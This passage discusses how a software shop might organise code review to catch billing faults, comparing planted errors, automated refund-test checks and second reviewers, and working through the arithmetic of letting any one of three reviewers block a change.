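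The shop needs a different *division of labour* if even its best developers miss the faults when they have the right information and plenty of time, or if they do well in the test but badly on planted errors in daily work. A program could reject any billing function that lacks a refund test, so that developers don't have to watch for something they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people screen each image, so a second reviewer may work as well as planted errors.

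The rule for combining verdicts then matters a lot. Under one rule, any one of three developers can stop a change. If each catches 39% of faults and objects to 10% of sound changes, and their mistakes are independent, together they will stop about 77% of the faults and 27% of the sound changes. This catches a larger share of faults than either new screen did, but it takes three times as many reviews, so the shop might reserve it for changes that move customers' money.
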